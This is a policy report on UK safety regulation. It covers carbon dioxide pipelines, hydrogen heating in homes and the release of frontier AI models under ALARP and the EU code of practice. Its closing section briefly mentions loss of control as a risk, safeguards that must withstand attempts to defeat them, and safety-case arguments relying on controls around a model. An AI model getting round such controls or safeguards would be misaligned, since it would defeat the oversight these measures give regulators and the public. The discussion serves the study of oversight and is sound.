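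If a route fails the screening, engineers assess it in more detail. For one settlement, they first assumed that everyone lived at the point nearest the pipe, which gave 9.9 expected casualties in 100,000 years, just under the limit. They then divided the area into strips at different distances from the pipe, and the figure fell to 3.3. For another settlement, they did a full risk assessment, using the actual positions of houses and roads and counting people up to about five kilometres away. The result was well below the criterion for societal risk in PD 8010.

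In every case that the engineers checked, the quick method was more cautious than the full assessment. This is good evidence that the quick method does not miss risks that the full assessment would find, but it is not evidence that the full assessment is right, because both rely on the same kind of predictions about how often thick-walled pipes fail and how the cloud spreads. If pipes failed ten times as often as predicted, both results would be ten times too low.

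The work also changed the pipeline code, PD 8010. The British Standards Institution updated it in 2015 at the government's request, after its committee had heard about National Grid's method. The code had previously grouped carbon dioxide with other non-flammable fluids. The new edition put it in the highest hazard category, alongside ammonia, and required calculations of societal risk.

The code also multiplies a basic separation distance by a factor for each substance. The committee gave dense-phase carbon dioxide a factor of 2.0 because this lay between the 1.25 for natural gas liquids and the 2.5 for ammonia, which is highly toxic. This is a simple form of reasoning from reference hazards. The committee acknowledged its limits, describing the factor as informative only and telling designers to support their choice with research.

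A company that needed a standard had supplied much of the evidence for it. The British Standards committee provided some outside scrutiny, but it had little independent experience of dense-phase pipelines to check the company's results against.

### The rupture at Satartia

In February 2020 a carbon dioxide pipeline owned by the American company Denbury ruptured near Satartia, Mississippi. Nobody died, but HSE's *Options assessment* (2024) reports that about 200 people had to leave their homes and 45 went to hospital.

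The American pipeline regulator traced the rupture to ground that had moved after heavy rain. It found that the weather and terrain had kept the cloud near the ground as it moved towards the village of Satartia, and that Denbury's dispersion model had underestimated the area a release could affect. The company had therefore not prepared residents or their emergency services for a leak.

The accident supports National Grid's decision to look beyond the distances used for natural gas. The danger came from a cloud that drifted to people some way from the pipe, as National Grid's engineers had expected. They had also advised avoiding land prone to landslides and warned that wind and terrain affect carbon dioxide clouds much more than they affect the heat from a gas fire.

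It also shows that a general method, such as a standard curve of risk against distance, cannot represent a particular valley on a still evening. The detailed airflow simulations that HSE suggests near populated areas would help, but only if someone has already recognised that the area is near enough to be at risk. At Satartia, the model that should have identified the village was wrong.

HSE noted that the accident showed how hard it is for emergency services to respond to a carbon dioxide release. Firefighters used to flammable gas leaks expect to keep people away from flames and sparks. A carbon dioxide cloud may instead require them to choose between evacuating people through it and keeping them indoors, where the gas builds up more slowly. They can choose well only if someone has planned for it in advance.

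### How carbon dioxide became a "dangerous fluid"

HSE proposed changing the law in its 2009 consultation, long before Satartia. As a precaution, it would add carbon dioxide to the list of dangerous fluids at any pressure or temperature. HSE admitted that knowledge and modelling were limited, but considered the evidence of risk enough to justify the change. It also argued that the industry needed to know the rules early and that proper regulation would help the public to trust an untested technology.

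The government had already launched a competition in 2007 to build a large carbon capture plant with public money. Its rules required developers to show that they would comply with the major hazard regulations as if carbon dioxide were on the list. This gave HSE some influence, but only over companies that wanted the money.

HSE's *Analysis of responses to the consultation on proposed amendments* (2010) records 29 responses to the consultation questions. In April 2010 HSE postponed the change for carbon dioxide so that it could learn from research and the first projects. Its *Update on the proposed amendments to the Pipelines Safety Regulations 1996* (2011) repeated that it was "too early" to legislate. The new coalition government had also made reducing regulation a priority.

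The competition then failed to produce a firm project. HSE's *Update on the Proposed Amendments to the Pipelines Safety Regulations (PSR) 1996* (2012), a paper for its board, concluded that the original urgency had gone and recommended keeping the matter under review. In the same paper, HSE's lawyers confirmed that the general duties of the 1974 Act alone could not compel an operator to notify HSE of a new pipeline carrying a fluid that was not on the list.

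Little changed until the government committed up to £21.7 billion to carbon capture in October 2024. That month HSE compared seven options and preferred to extend the existing rules for major hazards. It rejected guidance and publicity campaigns because they lack the legal force of regulations, and a nuclear-style licence because it would be out of proportion to the hazard.

HSE roughly estimated the yearly cost for each onshore pipeline at between £5,400 and £260,000, with a best estimate of £83,000, and thought that a major accident might cost about £1 billion. At the best estimate, the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented one such accident in about 12,000 years of pipeline operation. That figure falls to under 4,000 years at the highest cost and rises to about 185,000 at the lowest. HSE did not know how much the rules would reduce the risk, so it could not say whether they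 would pay for themselves at any of these costs.

HSE consulted again from June to August 2025 and received 77 responses (HSE's response to the consultation, 2026). Forty respondents agreed that carbon dioxide should be classed as a dangerous fluid, and fewer than ten disagreed. Many of the other responses concerned an unrelated proposal about helicopters for inspectors at offshore wind farms.

Britain still had no carbon dioxide pipelines in operation, so HSE had extrapolated the costs from oil and gas pipelines. Most of those who answered the cost questions chose "don't know". HSE had estimated £28,000 for writing a major accident prevention document, but four respondents suggested between £40,000 and £200,000. HSE raised its estimate by 25%, to £35,000, which is still below the lowest suggestion. It also raised its £7,900 estimate for planning emergency procedures with a local authority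 by 25%, although three respondents had suggested at least £50,000. Four companies are too few to establish a typical cost, but they knew more about the work than the respondents who chose "don't know".

In February 2026 HSE decided to go ahead with the change. The *Carbon Capture Utilisation and Storage and Offshore Hydrogen Production (Miscellaneous Amendments) Regulations* (2026) took effect on 6 April and added carbon dioxide "in any fluid state" to the list. This includes gas as well as dense phase, as HSE had proposed in 2009. HSE's *Regulating carbon capture utilisation and storage and offshore hydrogen production* confirms that a carbon capture pipeline now counts as a major accident hazard pipeline.

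Its operator must:

- notify HSE before building the pipeline, before using it and when certain things change;
- write a major accident prevention document and keep it up to date;
- prepare emergency procedures;
- fit emergency shutdown valves where pipelines of 40 millimetres or more in diameter rise to an offshore installation.

The local authority must prepare an emergency plan, and HSE advises on new buildings near the pipeline. Offshore carbon capture installations need HSE to accept a safety case before they can operate, but onshore pipelines do not.

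The change also leaves an inconsistency on land, because carbon dioxide is now a dangerous fluid in a carbon capture pipeline but not a dangerous substance under the regulations for major chemical sites. Those regulations apply to a capture plant only if it holds enough of another dangerous substance. HSE gave priority to pipelines and offshore storage because the industry was not planning to store large amounts onshore.

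### Whether HSE waited too long

The best defence of the delay is that it put nobody in danger, because the projects of 2010 never became working pipelines. A stricter law might have done some harm, because HSE limits new building around major accident hazard pipelines, and landowners could have faced restrictions based on poor models. The 1974 Act still required companies planning pipelines to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable. National Grid did its research and adopted the highest hazard category without any change in the law.

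HSE could also hope to write a better rule later. If experiments had shown that gas at low pressure was harmless, HSE could have exempted the pipelines carrying it and saved their operators money.

HSE had said it was waiting for the science, but it legislated two years before Skylark was due to finish. The 2026 rule covers every pressure, as the 2009 proposal did, and in 2024 HSE knew of no new evidence that contradicted its 2011 assessment. The difference was that companies were now designing real pipelines and the government was paying for them.

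The delay mattered most to the designers of those first pipelines. HSE wants notice of a major accident hazard pipeline at the end of the concept design stage, before the operator commits much money. By October 2024 some projects were already in planning and design, but their operators had no clear legal duty to give that notice. HSE's lawyers had pointed out the same gap in the general duties more than twelve years earlier.

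HSE could have imposed the cheap duties without the expensive ones. Requiring companies to notify it of any planned carbon dioxide pipeline would have cost them very little in 2010, and would not have blighted any land if HSE had held back the planning restrictions. It would also have let HSE see each design early, while the evidence on dispersion and toxicity was still coming in.

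## Hydrogen in the gas network and the test of being as safe as natural gas

About 85% of Britain's nearly 30 million homes burn natural gas for heat. Hydrogen produces no carbon dioxide when it burns, so the companies that run the local gas networks proposed to send it through their pipes to new boilers and hobs. They had no established good practice to follow. The *Safety Assessment* published in May 2021 by Hy4Heat, a government research programme, notes that no industry standard covered hydrogen in the existing gas network.

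Hy4Heat's engineers compared the total risk from hydrogen with the total risk from natural gas. Planners of carbon dioxide pipelines had also used natural gas as a comparison, but hydrogen would replace natural gas in people's kitchens. Millions of households already live with the risk from natural gas, so it seems fair to ask that hydrogen be no more dangerous.

### Why "no worse than natural gas" is a different test from ALARP

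Hy4Heat's criterion was that hydrogen should pose no greater risk than natural gas currently does, but the legal test is still ALARP. In March 2026 HSE confirmed that ALARP applies to the present gas system and to any use of hydrogen for heating, including trials. It had also told the gas networks to base their evidence on ALARP.

Comparing hydrogen with natural gas sets a limit on risk, whereas ALARP requires the company to take every reasonable precaution without setting a limit. A hydrogen system could therefore be safer than natural gas but fail ALARP because the company could reasonably do more, or be riskier but pass because no further precaution is reasonable.

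Suppose a company converts a million homes to hydrogen. Natural gas explosions used to kill 1.5 people a year in these homes. The table shows two possible hydrogen systems. In each, the cheapest remaining precaution would last 20 years and prevent half the deaths. The value of preventing one death is £2 million, as in the earlier example.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths a year | 1.4 | 1.8 |
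| Cheapest remaining precaution | A valve at £20 per home | An automatic shut-off system at £500 per home |
| Total cost | £20 million | £500 million |
| Deaths prevented in 20 years | 14 | 18 |
| Value of preventing them | £28 million | £36 million |
| No worse than natural gas? | Yes | No |
| ALARP? | No | Yes |

The company would break the law by leaving a valve out of System A, even though System A is safer than natural gas, because the valve costs less than the monetary value of the deaths it prevents. System B is more dangerous than natural gas, but the only precaution left costs almost 14 times its benefit, which is grossly disproportionate even by the strictest of HSE's old working figures.

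The verdict on System B assumes that the homes must use hydrogen. Regulators prefer measures that remove a hazard altogether, and replacing gas with an electric heat pump removes the explosion hazard from the home. But a gas network cannot choose how its customers heat their homes. In practice the government makes that choice, and ALARP applies only to what the network does afterwards, so much of the argument about hydrogen concerns a decision that the network does not make.

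### How engineers build the comparison

A quantified risk assessment (QRA) of gas in homes follows each kind of leak through to its consequences. Its result can be a number of injuries or the potential loss of life (PLL), which is the expected number of deaths a year across the whole system. For each kind of leak, the engineers multiply four quantities:

deaths per year = leaks per year × chance that the gas builds up × chance that it ignites × average deaths per explosion

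Adding the results for every kind of leak gives the PLL. The engineers do the whole calculation twice, once for each gas.

Sound pipes do not seem to leak hydrogen, even though its molecules are small. HyDelta, a Dutch research programme that reviewed the British work, concluded that a switch to hydrogen would not cause more leaks, but that each leak would release a larger volume of gas, about 1.3 times as much for very small leaks and up to 2.9 times as much for bigger ones. The upper figure follows from hydrogen being about eight times less dense than natural gas. Flow through a large hole at a given pressure varies with the inverse square root of density, so about √8, or 2.8, times as much gas escapes.

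Hydrogen rises and spreads faster than natural gas, so it escapes faster through a vent near the ceiling. Hy4Heat's engineers released both gases in cupboards and in a typical house, and modelled how they would build up in airtight and draughty rooms. They also allowed for people smelling the leak, opening a window or turning off the supply.

Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations of 4% to 75%, compared with 5% to 15% for methane, the main component of natural gas. A spark can ignite hydrogen with about a fifteenth of the energy needed to ignite methane. Hy4Heat tested whether ordinary household electrical items would ignite each gas.

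The engineers used experiments and models to estimate the pressure from each explosion, whether part of the building would collapse, and how badly the people inside would be hurt.

Modest differences add up quickly when they are multiplied. The figures below are invented to show how, for 1,000 leaks of one size.

| | Natural gas | Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of build-up | 5% | 10% |
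| Chance of ignition | 10% | 15% |
| Deaths per explosion | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Hydrogen is three times as dangerous in this example, although it leaks no more often and its explosions are no worse.

The ratio between the two gases is usually more reliable than either total because errors that affect both gases equally cancel out. If there are really 2,000 leaks a year, both totals double and hydrogen is still three times as dangerous. Calculations for a new reactor lack this advantage because there is no similar, familiar technology to compare it with. But an error that affects only hydrogen changes the ratio by the same factor. If hydrogen ignites 30% of the time instead of 15%, it is six times as dangerous.

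Engineers can check the model's natural gas results against accident records, but they have no such records for hydrogen in homes. In HyDelta's *QRA of hydrogen in the built environment*, the calculated risk from natural gas leaks inside homes closely matched the limited real data. This match is good evidence for the leak frequencies, which the model uses for both gases, but it cannot confirm the figures for how hydrogen ignites and explodes.

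### What Hy4Heat predicted

Hy4Heat predicted how many fires and explosions, and how many injuries, there would be each year if British homes used natural gas and if they used hydrogen. It also tested hydrogen with two excess flow valves, which close when gas flows faster than the appliances could need, for example when someone cuts through a pipe.

| | Natural gas | Hydrogen | Hydrogen with two valves |
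|---|---|---|---|
| Fires and explosions a year | 9 | 39 | 26 |
| Injuries a year | 17 | 65 | 16 |
| Injuries per fire or explosion | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |

Without the valves, hydrogen caused about four times as many explosions and injuries as natural gas. With them, it caused slightly fewer injuries but still almost three times as many explosions. Whether hydrogen passes the test therefore depends on whether injuries or explosions are counted. Injuries are the better measure of harm, but people who see three times as many damaged houses in the news may not agree that hydrogen is as safe as natural gas.

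Hy4Heat found that 97% of reported leaks come from holes of two millimetres or less, which do not produce a flammable cloud large enough to injure anyone. Holes of three to seven millimetres can fill a small room with flammable gas. Excess flow valves close only when the flow exceeds a set limit of at most 20 cubic metres an hour, roughly the rate at which hydrogen escapes from a seven-millimetre hole. They therefore stop the largest leaks, which cause the worst explosions, but let many medium-sized leaks continue.

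The margin of one injury a year is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. It also depends on the valves being in place and working. If a share q of homes had no working valves, the predicted number of injuries would be 16 + 49q, which exceeds the natural gas figure of 17 once q is above about 2%. A national programme would have to install and maintain the valves almost perfectly to stay below that figure.

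The engineers left some dangers out of the QRA, and two of the omissions make hydrogen seem more dangerous than it is, compared with natural gas. The QRA covered only fires and explosions, so it left out poisoning by carbon monoxide, which natural gas can produce and hydrogen cannot. It also excluded faults in appliances. About 40% of current fires and explosions inside homes happen because an appliance, usually a hob, has no device to cut off the gas when the flame goes out. Every new hydrogen appliance would have this device.

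Full Fact's *Headlines exaggerate danger of hydrogen boilers* criticised newspapers for reporting the higher risk without this context. It noted that Hy4Heat expected the real risks from hydrogen to be lower than it had calculated, and that the government had accused the press of cherry-picking.

The benefit from safer hobs would come from replacing old appliances, though, which a company could do without changing the gas. Britain is also replacing old iron gas mains with plastic ones, regardless of what happens with hydrogen. Comparing a future hydrogen system with today's natural gas system credits hydrogen with these improvements. It is fairer to compare it with a natural gas system that has had the same improvements, some of which ALARP may require anyway.

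### How far HSE's endorsement went

HSE's specialists questioned the Hy4Heat team for about a year, and the team revised its documents in response. HSE's *Hy4Heat* (2021), an inspector's memo on the outcome, records that the risks from hydrogen are "no greater than those for natural gas" in a limited range of situations and with extra controls.

The homes had to be two-storey and built of brick or stone, though small shops and restaurants of a similar kind could also qualify. Hy4Heat had excluded blocks of flats, houses in multiple occupation, prefabricated buildings and homes with mechanical ventilation. The main controls were:

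- new hydrogen appliances, certified by an independent body;
- a new meter, preferably outdoors, with one excess flow valve built in and a second valve near the point where the gas enters the home;
- a test of the home's pipes for leaks, and repairs where the visible pipework falls short of current standards;
- vents of 10,000 square millimetres, the area of a square with 10-centimetre sides, within half a metre of the ceiling in rooms with gas appliances or much pipework;
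- the same smell that suppliers add to natural gas, with alarms for residents who cannot smell it.

The finding covered only the part of the system beyond the emergency control valve, which householders use to shut off their gas. It did not cover the pipes in the street, emergency arrangements, staff training or the conversion itself. HSE wanted anyone running a trial to address all of these in a separate site assessment.

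The memo recommended a letter confirming that Hy4Heat's work was an adequate basis for designing trials and assessing their risks. *Evaluation of Hy4Heat final report*, a review for the government, went too far in concluding from the letter that there were "no substantial safety barriers" to demonstration projects, since HSE had listed more than a dozen subjects that a trial would still have to cover. The Royal Academy of Engineering was more careful. In a passage quoted in The Chemical Engineer's *Home hydrogen is it safe*, it described the work as a basis for designing trials and noted that flats, poorly ventilated housing and the supply network still had to be dealt with.

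HSE's memo also described a gap in the law. The operator of a natural gas network must write a safety case and have HSE accept it before gas flows. This rule applies only to gas that is mainly methane, so it covers a blend with 20% hydrogen but not pure hydrogen, which is less familiar. A company supplying pure hydrogen still has the general duty to reduce risk, and HSE expected it to produce something much like a safety case, but nobody had to accept it before supply began.

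HSE later considered closing the gap. Its *Future Hydrogen Regulatory Framework* suggests extending the two main sets of gas safety regulations to pure hydrogen. According to its *Call for Evidence on 100% Hydrogen Heating*, however, HSE did not intend to start changing the regulations until the government had decided whether homes would use hydrogen.

### The wider evidence programme

A decision about the whole country needed evidence on far more than two-storey houses. HSE listed 65 things for the gas industry to demonstrate and set up groups of its own specialists to review the results, on subjects from the strength of materials to working procedures. This is an unusually active role for a regulator. It gave the companies a clear list to work through, which first users of a new technology often lack, but a regulator that helps decide what evidence is needed may find it harder to notice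 later that something is missing.

The networks organised much of their work around a different test from HSE's. *End user safety evidence research programme*, a presentation from their trade body, the Energy Networks Association, lists three questions for the programme's work on homes: whether the evidence covered all 65 items, whether hydrogen was "as safe as" natural gas, and whether homes could be converted safely and practicably. The presentation also shows the evidence feeding into a demonstration that the risk is ALARP, so the networks knew about both tests. But a team that sets out to match natural gas has little reason to look for precautions that would make hydrogen safer than natural gas.

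Engineers on H21, a research programme led by the gas networks, removed 215 pipes, joints and fittings from the existing network in the street and tested them with hydrogen and methane. Of these, 41 leaked. Everything that leaked hydrogen also leaked methane, and repairs that stopped one gas stopped the other. This is the best kind of evidence in the comparison because the engineers tested the old equipment that a conversion would use.

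They also updated a computer model that consultants built in the 1990s to decide which iron mains the networks should replace first. A technical report in the H2 Knowledge Centre, the gas engineers' online library, describes changes to how the model predicts gas collecting and exploding in a building. The engineers checked the model's predictions against experience with natural gas, so its hydrogen predictions depend on experiments.

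To convert a street to hydrogen, workers must push the natural gas out of the pipes. If the hydrogen moves too slowly, the two gases can form layers and mix, so engineers ran 32 sets of tests to find the minimum safe speed. Another study used helium to see how a very light gas would spread through real homes without risking an explosion. Modelling in a third study suggested that hydrogen would carry no more dust along the pipes than natural gas does, so the H2 Knowledge Centre reports that the existing filters should still work.

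### The ignition at Redcar

One of the most useful results came from a small accidental ignition at the EcoHouse, a hydrogen test house in Redcar. Some of the pipework had stood idle, and air had got into the isolated pipe and mixed with the hydrogen there. The networks commissioned a report, now in the H2 Knowledge Centre, to explain the ignition and propose ways to prevent another.

Air getting into a pipe matters more for hydrogen because less of it is needed to make the contents flammable. Natural gas burns only when it makes up 15% or less of the mixture, so a pipe full of it has to become at least 85% air before its contents can ignite. Hydrogen burns at concentrations up to 75%, so 25% air is enough.

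Hy4Heat had concentrated on gas escaping from a pipe into a room. Air entering a pipe can also lead to an explosion, but this is rare enough with natural gas that a hazard list based on gas industry records could easily omit it. Comparing hydrogen with natural gas works well for hazards that both fuels share, but it doesn't reveal those that only hydrogen has. The test house served its purpose by revealing the problem in a building where few people could be hurt.

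### HSE's assessment of March 2026

HSE finished its review of the national evidence in March 2026 and sent its assessment to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The evidence covered a much wider range of buildings and uses than any trial would.

Michael Barnard, an energy strategist who opposes hydrogen heating, reports in CleanTechnica's *The Scottish Home Hydrogen Trial And The Ethics Of Delay* (2026) that the assessment was less favourable to hydrogen than the 2021 memo. He writes that HSE put the PLL for houses in the hydrogen base case at about 2.6 times the figure for natural gas, and that it still saw the potential for greater damage from hydrogen incidents after the planned safety measures. He concludes that, on current evidence, hydrogen is less safe than natural gas.

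The figure of 2.6 describes homes without the extra safety measures, which nobody proposes to build, so it does not establish that by itself. Hy4Heat's own ratio for injuries in such homes was higher, at 3.8. For hydrogen to match natural gas, the measures would have to prevent about 62% of the deaths in HSE's base case. The comparison depends on the PLL for homes with the measures in place, which Barnard does not give.

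The finding about greater damage is more serious for hydrogen, because it applies even with the measures in place. But it concerns only how bad an incident could be, and PLL also depends on how often incidents happen. If hydrogen explosions were twice as deadly and half as frequent, the PLL would be the same as for natural gas. HSE might still object, since it generally gives more weight to consequences when the likelihood is uncertain.

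HSE's two assessments can both be right, because the 2021 assessment covered a narrow group of houses with a strict list of controls, and the 2026 assessment covered the country's housing as a whole. Hydrogen could be as safe as natural gas in a well-ventilated brick house but more dangerous in a tower block.

The networks' studies point to a more favourable conclusion. According to one report in the H2 Knowledge Centre, the risk from pipes inside the home after conversion would still be "Broadly Acceptable", the lowest of HSE's three bands of risk. That may well be true even if hydrogen is several times as dangerous as natural gas. The finding would reassure an individual householder, but it would not show that hydrogen is as safe as natural gas or excuse a network from fitting an inexpensive valve.

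Critics compare hydrogen with electric heat pumps rather than natural gas. A briefing published by Hydrogen Central calls hydrogen less safe in homes than heat pumps, and Barnard argues that heat pumps remove the danger of gas leaks and explosions from the home, though electrical faults remain. Natural gas is the right reference for someone deciding whether to accept a change of fuel in an existing boiler, but a lenient one for a government that intends to replace the boilers anyway.

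HSE's own modelling is still in progress. In October 2026, a minister was asked when revised hydrogen models would be ready for use in planning decisions, and replied that the main research would continue into the 2027/28 financial year (UK Parliament, *Hydrogen*, 2026). The answer concerns land-use advice, not home heating specifically, but the two draw on much of the same science.

### The H100 Fife trial

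The other way to deal with an uncertain risk is to limit how many people it can reach. SGN, the gas network for Scotland and southern England, planned to do this with H100 Fife, a trial in Buckhaven and Denbeath, Scotland. The government's guidance *Hydrogen heating* (2024) describes a new network, laid beside the existing one, to supply around 300 homes whose occupants have opted in. An electrolyser makes the hydrogen locally by splitting water with electricity.

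HSE could not authorise the trial. If it was satisfied that SGN could run the trial safely, it would write to SGN, the energy regulator Ofgem and the government, who would all have to consider its conclusions before the trial went ahead. By March 2026 HSE had reviewed SGN's evidence. It can take enforcement action if SGN breaks the law during the trial. HSE's opinion carries great weight in practice, because a company that ignored it would find it hard to keep its funding or defend itself in court, but the opinion lacks the legal force of a refusal to accept a safety case.

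The small number of homes limits the harm even if the predictions are badly wrong. Barnard describes a two-year trial, so 300 homes would give 600 home-years. Hy4Heat's prediction of 39 explosions a year without valves, across about 25 million gas-heated homes, is one explosion in roughly 640,000 home-years. If the true rate were 100 times higher, the chance of an explosion during the trial would still be less than one in ten.

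For the same reason, the trial can provide almost no evidence of how often explosions happen. By the same arithmetic as for software tests, 600 home-years without an explosion would give 95% confidence only that the rate is below one in 200 home-years. To show that it is below one in 640,000 home-years, SGN would have to supply the 300 homes for about 6,400 years without an explosion.

SGN can count the common events that come before an accident, such as small leaks, false alarms, valves that close for no reason, and vents that people block because of the draught. It can also time how quickly engineers reach a home after someone reports a smell. Finding that 10% of households covered their vents, for example, would show before anyone was hurt that the assumptions behind the QRA needed to change.

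The features that make the trial safer also make it less like a national conversion. A new network has none of the old iron joints that a converted street might have. Volunteers may look after their equipment better than other people, and engineers can give each home more attention in a trial of 300 than in a conversion of millions. A good result would support a slightly larger trial in similar homes, but not a national conversion.

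Consent to the trial is also incomplete. Barnard reports that households receive £1,000 for joining and free natural gas appliances when the trial ends, in an area where more than half the neighbourhoods are among Scotland's most deprived fifth. He considers this exploitative, though others might see it as fair payment for a small risk and some inconvenience. Either way, the volunteers' neighbours have not been paid or asked, and an explosion in a terraced house could harm them too.

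Smeeton reported in *Hydrogen home heating trial delayed* that the start of SGN's trial had been put back a year, to summer 2025. Barnard wrote in April 2026 that the trial was going ahead that Easter. He expects households to go back to natural gas afterwards.

### The cancelled trials and the government's decision

The Fife trial was meant to be the first and smallest of several steps. In 2020 the government promised to support a village trial and to set out plans for a possible hydrogen town by the end of the decade. Each step would have exposed more people, but only after the previous one had produced evidence.

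The later steps never happened. The candidates for the village trial were Redcar and Whitby, a district of Ellesmere Port in Cheshire. Both plans would have converted existing streets, so residents could not have kept their natural gas. The government dropped Whitby in July 2023 after strong local opposition. It dropped Redcar that December, saying the main source of hydrogen would not be available, although residents had objected there too. It shelved the town trial in May 2024.

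The opposition in the two villages shows that residents may reject hydrogen even if it is predicted to injure no more people than natural gas. HSE had found in 2021 that hydrogen could be as safe in suitable homes, but residents were being asked to accept an unfamiliar danger for a benefit that would go mostly to the country as a whole.

Cost weakened the case for hydrogen as much as safety concerns did. In its *Technical annex* (2023), the National Infrastructure Commission, which advises the government, found no public policy case for heating buildings with hydrogen. It assumed that hydrogen could be made safe and did not assess whether it could. Making hydrogen from electricity and burning it in a boiler uses far more electricity than a heat pump does to provide the same warmth.

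The previous government had promised a decision on home heating in 2026. In February 2026 the Scottish Government asked UK ministers to wait for the results from Fife, according to Homebuilding & Renovating's *Scotland urges UK not to rush hydrogen home heating decision*. Accounts of what followed differ. Barnard wrote in April that the government's guidance now ruled out hydrogen for home heating, and *Why Britain is saying no to hydrogen boilers* (2026) described much of the original plan as abandoned. Joule Post's *Your Hydrogen-Ready Boiler Still Burns Gas Today and May Never Switch* (2026) was more cautious in November, reporting that the government calls hydrogen heating unproven and that no street in the UK has a conversion date.

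## What a frontier AI developer can show today

No UK law requires the developer of a frontier AI model to show that the model's risks are as low as reasonably practicable before releasing it. A developer that wanted to show this anyway could draw on company policies, a European code and a few published experiments, but no British regulator has recognised any practice for this purpose.

### What the law covers

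The 1974 Act applies to AI that people use at work. In its current statement on AI, HSE confirms that employers have the same duty to assess and reduce risks from AI as from any other technology. HSE wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel", and plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27.

Suppliers also have duties under section 6 of the Act, which the government has said applies to AI software supplied for use at work (in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions*). They must do whatever testing is necessary to ensure that the software is safe, but they choose which tests to run.

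These duties suit a model that advises the operators of a chemical plant, but are a poor fit for one that a stranger uses at home to plan an attack. Section 3, which protects outsiders from the way a firm runs its business, could arguably cover this misuse, but HSE describes its role in AI mainly in terms of workplaces and workplace products. Even if section 3 did apply, the developer would not need anyone's consent before release.

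The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale harms that arise from what these models can do. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary. Following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

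A developer that signs the code defines tiers of capability for each major risk, including at least one tier that its model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each tier would need. Before release, it assesses the model and decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin in case tests are faulty or people get round the safeguards. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation fail.

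The report resembles a safety case, but its test differs from ALARP. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may stop once it has met them, whereas a British dutyholder with a tolerable risk must keep looking for reasonably practicable improvements. In one respect the code is more demanding than HSE, which does not normally enforce best practice. Under the code, appropriate measures will often mean at least the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice.

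The American arrangement is harder to describe because little of it is public. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 that asked developers to give the government voluntary access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, other regulators cannot adopt the framework's standard of evidence.

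### Models "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model

The European code relaxes some requirements for a model that resembles an earlier "safe reference model". The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The code assumes that developers have this knowledge of their own models. The reference model must also have been through the full assessment, with a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Commission published the code in July 2025.

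A new model then counts as a "similarly safe or safer model" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in design, capabilities or safeguards, and has no other reason, to expect a materially higher risk.

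The developer may then release the new model without an independent external evaluation of that risk, and it does not have to publish a summary of its report. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models of different sizes together. If the company shows that the largest model is safe and gives a smaller one similar safeguards, it can rely on a comparison with the largest for the smaller one.

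This is reasoning from a reference hazard. Like the comparison of hydrogen with natural gas, it sets a limit but does not address whether the developer could do more. Some models also qualify as reference models because they were already on sale, even if nobody had assessed them under the code. A developer most needs a substitute for good practice when assessing the most capable models, but the rule is of little use for them, because a model that clearly outscores every predecessor on the relevant benchmarks fails the second condition.

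### Whether good practice exists yet

HSE has not recognised any standard as good practice for releasing frontier models, and it describes benchmarks for using AI as still developing.

The European code, by contrast, calls a method "best practice" if the providers of the most advanced models accept it as the best available. The European Commission says only a small number of companies are such providers, so they could create best practice by agreeing with one another, which would not be enough for HSE.

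Other published documents have less authority. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) calls its contents "promising ideas" and says they are not policy that developers must follow. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has released a template that anyone may copy for a company safety framework under the European code. METR says the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

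The table separates what the code settles for all its signatories from what it leaves to each of them.

| Subject | What the code settles | What each developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | At least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation | Which scenarios to study, and in how much detail |
| Thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capability | Where each tier begins |
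| Testing | Rigorous tests, usually with outside evaluators as well | Which tests to run and what result would cause alarm |
| Safeguards | They must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them | Which safeguards to use |
| Release | Only if the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin | What is acceptable and how wide the margin is |
| Theft of the model | A list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same aims | Which attackers to defend against, beyond a required minimum |

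Protection against theft comes closest to established good practice. The code lists encryption, multi-factor authentication and background checks, which are familiar from other industries. A developer could treat theft as a hazard for which good practice exists but may need strengthening, given the value of what it protects. The industry has agreed on what to consider when deciding whether to release a model, but not on the thresholds.

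Even human uplift trials, the most direct way of measuring danger, were not yet common practice in 2025. In these trials, some people attempt a task with a model and others attempt it without. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that only one of seven major developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial for biological weapons. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon.

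### Safety cases for AI

In 2024 several researchers proposed that AI developers borrow the safety case from older industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four arguments a developer might make: that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, that the model would behave well even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers consider it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how to produce such a case and how companies and governments might use it. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues then published a template for arguing that a model cannot give much help with cyber attacks.

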